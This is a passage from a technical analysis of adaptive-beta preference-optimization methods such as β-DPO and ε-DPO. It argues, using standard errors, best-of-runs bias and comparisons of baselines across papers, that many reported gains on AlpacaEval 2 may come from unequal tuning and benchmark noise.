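$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{805}} \approx 0.017,$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, report somewhat smaller figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 1.5 points for raw win rates and 0.8 for length-controlled (LC) ones. One likely reason is that AlpacaEval 2 gives partial credit according to the judge's confidence instead of counting only wins and losses.

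If each LC win rate has an error of 0.8 points, the difference between two of them has an error of about 1.1 points. The true figure is probably a little lower, because both models answer the same questions and some of the random error cancels.

This error covers only the choice of questions. Retraining the same model with another seed also changes the score. If we assume that this adds a standard deviation of 1 point per run, the error of a difference between two single runs rises to 1.8 points. Averaging five seeds per method lowers it to 1.3, but more seeds cannot lower it below 1.1 because the questions stay the same. A true gain of 1 point is therefore hard to establish on this benchmark, even with many seeds.

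*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* found that scores vary more at the low betas where the best settings tend to be, so the problem is probably worse there.

Choosing the best of several runs adds a bias as well as noise. The table gives the expected score of the best run, relative to the average, when all settings are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

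| Runs to choose from | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess if one standard deviation is 1.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.4 points |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.2 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.8 points |
| 24 | 1.95 | 3.3 points |

A method tuned with 12 tries would score 1.3 points higher on average than an equally good method tuned with three. This bias should be smaller in real searches, because some settings are too poor to have a chance of scoring best and because all runs are evaluated on the same questions. It roughly cancels when both methods get the same number of tries.

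### Search effort and reported gains

The next table lists the tuning searches for several adaptive methods and their gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. For MallowsPO and AdaDPO, the gain is the score of the method's best run minus the score of DPO's best run.

| Method | Settings tried for DPO | Settings tried for the adaptive method | Gain in LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-DPO | scores copied from another paper | 12 | 6.1 and 8.8 points |
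| LSC-DPO | 5 betas | 8 targets | 3.5 and 4.9 points |
| β-DPO | not stated | not stated | 2.6 and 2.9 points |
| AdaDPO | 16 | 16 | 1.9 points |
| MallowsPO-θ | 6 | 6 | 0.6 points |
| SP²DPO, default annotation | 3 betas | 1 | −0.6 to −0.1 points |

The gains are smaller where DPO had at least as large a hyperparameter search as the method it was compared with, as we would expect if unequal tuning accounted for much of the larger gains. But the experiments used different models and data, and they cover only six methods. MallowsPO and the capped version of AdaDPO also differ only slightly from ordinary DPO, so their effects might be small regardless of how the baseline was tuned.

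β-DPO and ε-DPO need a closer look, because other papers use their AlpacaEval 2 scores as evidence that adaptive beta works.

### β-DPO on AlpacaEval 2

Wu and colleagues tested β-DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and said that all settings followed those of Meng and colleagues. They also applied the adjustment to SimPO. Since they trained their own baselines, we can compare them with Meng and colleagues' baselines.

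| Method | Trained by | Mistral LC | Mistral raw | Llama-3 LC | Llama-3 raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Meng and colleagues | 26.8% | 24.9% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| DPO | Wu and colleagues | 21.0% | 21.6% | 40.4% | 37.4% |
| β-DPO | Wu and colleagues | 23.6% | 20.4% | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 32.1% | 34.8% | 44.7% | 40.5% |
| SimPO | Wu and colleagues | 28.5% | 30.6% | 44.4% | 39.0% |
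| β-SimPO | Wu and colleagues | 30.5% | 32.1% | 46.0% | 40.2% |

On Llama-3, Wu and colleagues' baselines are within half a point of Meng and colleagues' original results on length-controlled win rate. On Mistral, their DPO baseline scored 5.8 points lower than the original and their SimPO baseline 3.6 points lower. Both adaptive versions also scored below the original fixed-beta models. β-DPO reached 23.6%, compared with 26.8% for Meng and colleagues' ordinary DPO.

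Both baselines are low, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the training pairs, the judge version or the way the models generated their answers. A shared cause would not necessarily favour β-DPO. But if the settings were a poor fit for Mistral, part of β-DPO's gain could come from correcting a badly chosen beta, which a search over beta values would also have fixed.

The description of the data leaves it unclear whether the set-ups match. Wu and colleagues name UltraChat-200k, a collection of example conversations, as their dataset, but Meng and colleagues used it only for supervised fine-tuning of base models, not for the instruction-tuned models in the table. The mention of UltraChat is probably a slip, since DPO needs preference pairs and the Llama-3 baselines agree closely. Anyone reproducing the Mistral result would still need to check which pairs the code loads.

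The Llama-3 comparison is therefore the stronger one. β-DPO's lead of 2.9 points in LC win rate is about 2.6 standard errors if we count only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and 1.6 if we also assume a standard error of 1 point per run from training. According to the paper's NeurIPS checklist, error bars accompany the main results, but the tables don't include any.

β-DPO's raw win rates are less encouraging, with a gain of 0.8 points on Llama-3 and a loss of 1.2 on Mistral. When the LC win rate rises but the raw one doesn't, the usual reason is shorter answers. Shorter answers can be a real improvement, but the method's reasoning about data quality doesn't obviously predict them. β-SimPO improved more consistently, gaining 1.2 to 2.0 points on all four measures.

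The AlpacaEval 2 results also do not separate the filter from the change in beta. Wu and colleagues did separate them on Anthropic HH, where the filter alone produced between a third and three quarters of the improvement, depending on the model. If the proportions were similar on Llama-3, dynamic beta would account for 1 or 2 of the 2.9 points, which is too little to detect with one run per method.

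In later papers, β-DPO doesn't reliably beat DPO with a reasonable fixed beta. Across the three set-ups in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* and Qu and colleagues' Llama run at an initial beta of 0.01, its score minus DPO's ranged from +1.4 to −2.6 points and averaged almost zero. These results come from different models and probably different β-DPO settings, so the average isn't an estimate of the true effect.

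### ε-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

ε-DPO has much higher scores. Lee and colleagues used the preference pairs that Meng and colleagues had released for the same two models. The table compares their results with the DPO and SimPO scores that they copied from Meng and colleagues.

| Model and measure | DPO | SimPO | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 LC | 26.8% | 32.1% | 35.6% |
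| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 raw | 24.9% | 34.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 LC | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 raw | 37.9% | 40.5% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 33.8% | 36.7% |

ε-DPO beats DPO on all six measures. Its LC leads of 8.8 and 6.1 points are too large to blame on the choice of questions, and picking the best of 12 runs should add at most 2 or 3 points. On Arena-Hard, the lead on Mistral shrinks to 0.9 points. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 35%, a simple standard error is about 2.1 points, so even the 4.1-point lead on Llama-3 is only moderately strong evidence.

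The 12 runs covered four learning rates and three values of ε. All started from a beta of 0.01, which Lee and colleagues describe as the best value for DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues chose an ε of 0.01 for both models and learning rates of 0.0000003 for Mistral and 0.0000007 for Llama-3. The Mistral learning rate is the lowest they tried, so the best one may be lower.

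The numbers of runs may have been similar. Meng and colleagues tried three betas for DPO and say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. If they combined those betas with four learning rates, DPO also had 12 runs. The more serious problem is that two groups trained and evaluated the models separately. Copying is understandable here, since Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their set-up for fairer comparisons. But Wu and colleagues claimed to use the same set-up, and their Mistral baseline scored 5.8 points lower.

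DPO scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct also vary a great deal from paper to paper:

| Source of the DPO score | LC win rate |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | 38.0% |
| Meng and colleagues | 40.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 40.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, best of 6 settings | 42.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, three epochs with further tuning | 43.7% |
| Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, best of 16 settings | 46.4% |
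| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* | 46.8% |

The scores for ordinary DPO span almost 9 points, and the two highest match or exceed ε-DPO's 46.4%. Not all of these differences come from tuning. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues ranked the training responses with ArmoRM, while Lee and colleagues used pairs ranked by PairRM, and that choice alone can change scores substantially. ε-DPO might well have done better with ArmoRM too. Still, its 6-point lead over a copied DPO score is not large compared with how much DPO's own score varies between experiments.

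A matched baseline would have been easy to add. Setting ε to zero turns ε-DPO into ordinary DPO, so adding that value to the search would have produced DPO runs at all four learning rates with the same code, pairs and judge. Lee and colleagues report that each training run took less than two hours on 16 A100 GPUs, so these four runs would have taken less than eight hours in total. Eight more runs would have covered the lower fixed betas of 0.005 and 0.002.

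ε-DPO's results are therefore too good to dismiss as noise, but they don't show that adaptation produced them. A better learning rate, a lower average beta and differences in evaluation are all still possible.

### What equal tuning did to other methods

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, reports one of the largest matched comparisons of preference-training methods. The comparison did not include an adaptive beta, but its results show how differences between methods tend to change when every method gets a thorough hyperparameter search.

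The study compared eight methods, with at least six betas and four learning rates for each, so every method had at least 24 runs in each set-up. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Reddit TL;DR, where GPT-4o compared 500 summaries with reference summaries, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | TL;DR win rate, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
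|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The first four rows are pairwise methods, whose loss depends on the difference between the scores of the two responses. The other four are pointwise methods, which push each response's score up or down separately. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. Within the pairwise group, the differences are about as large as the confidence intervals, which are roughly ±2 points. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other.

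Equal tuning also changed which method came out ahead. On a Mistral-7B base model, Meng and colleagues had reported LC win rates of 11.8% for IPO, 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same kind of model and the same two datasets, IPO had the highest LC win rate of all eight methods, at 24.5%. Training details other than the search may have contributed. But Meng and colleagues say they tuned their baselines carefully, and such a statement is evidently not enough to show that a baseline was close to its best.

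Tuning a single fixed beta had a large effect by itself. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta to ORPO and ASFT, which originally had none, and compared the best value with a beta of 1, keeping each method's best learning rate. On the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning beta raised the LC win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. Most gains reported for adaptive beta are this size or smaller, so a badly tuned fixed-beta baseline can easily produce them.

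Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the LC win rates of each method's three best configurations, which guards against lucky runs. On the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method still had a higher average than every pointwise one. Papers on adaptive beta could do the same without extra runs, since a search already produces the necessary ones.

ORPO makes these results slightly more relevant to per-pair beta. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the part of its loss that compares the two responses:

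$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\Delta}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and $p(y_l)$ is the rejected response's typical probability per token (the geometric mean). The bound is close when the two averages are similar. In effect, ORPO multiplies beta by $1/(1-p(y_l))$, which is 1.4 for a rejected response with a typical token probability of 0.3 and 3.3 for one with 0.7. ORPO therefore gives a larger beta to pairs whose rejected response is still likely under the policy.

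SimPO compares the same average log-probabilities as ORPO, but with one fixed beta and a fixed target margin. After equal tuning, ORPO scored 0.6 points lower than SimPO on Arena-Hard and 1.4 points lower on TL;DR, so its implicit per-pair beta gave no clear advantage. This is weak evidence about adaptive beta in general, because SimPO's target margin may have helped and ORPO's multiplier was not designed to track pair quality.

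### Dispersion scaling as one component

*RainbowPO* tests an adaptive beta more directly. Zhao and colleagues took seven kinds of modification from earlier preference-training methods and added them to DPO to see which help. One is the dispersion scaling from *MallowsPO*, which gives prompts with low entropy a larger beta. Zhao also co-wrote *MallowsPO*, so this is not an independent replication, but the group had no obvious reason to make the component look bad.

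Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs ranked by ArmoRM and evaluated each model on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. The table shows how many points dispersion scaling added to each score when applied to plain DPO, to DPO with length normalisation (dividing each log-ratio by the length of the response), and to a version of RainbowPO that already had every other component.

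| Added to | GPT-4 Turbo, LC | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, LC | Llama-3-70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −0.74 | −0.85 | +2.28 | −0.06 |
| DPO with length normalisation | +1.65 | −0.01 | +0.51 | −0.74 |
| RainbowPO without dispersion scaling | +3.14 | +2.04 | +0.57 | −0.26 |

On plain DPO, the average change is only 0.16 points, and the LC win rate rose under one judge and fell under the other. The result for RainbowPO looks better, since 3.14 points is nearly three standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. But under the other judge, the LC gain in the same comparison was only 0.57 points. The component may help more in combination with others, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or GPT-4 Turbo may have scored that one model higher because of something specific to it.

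To limit the number of runs, Zhao and colleagues added components one at a time and tuned only the settings they expected to matter most at each stage. Each later component therefore builds on the earlier choices, and the search was not designed to isolate its effect. Even a change to the learning-rate warm-up, which has nothing to do with preferences, raised the LC win rate by 1.1 points.

Dispersion scaling may also raise the average beta. The formula in *RainbowPO* lacks the constant that keeps the average multiplier at 1 in *MallowsPO*. If the code follows the formula, a prompt with 10% of the maximum entropy gets a multiplier of 2.3, and one with 25% gets 1.4. Most prompts would then have a larger beta than they would without the scaling, which could explain some of the gain. A run without dispersion scaling, at a fixed beta about twice as large, would test this.

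Later in the paper, Zhao and colleagues tuned their plain DPO baseline further so that it could compete with the finished method. Its LC win rate under GPT-4 Turbo rose from 41.9% to 43.7%, and the other three scores rose too, for an average gain of 1.5 points. Dispersion scaling alone had added about a tenth of that average gain.
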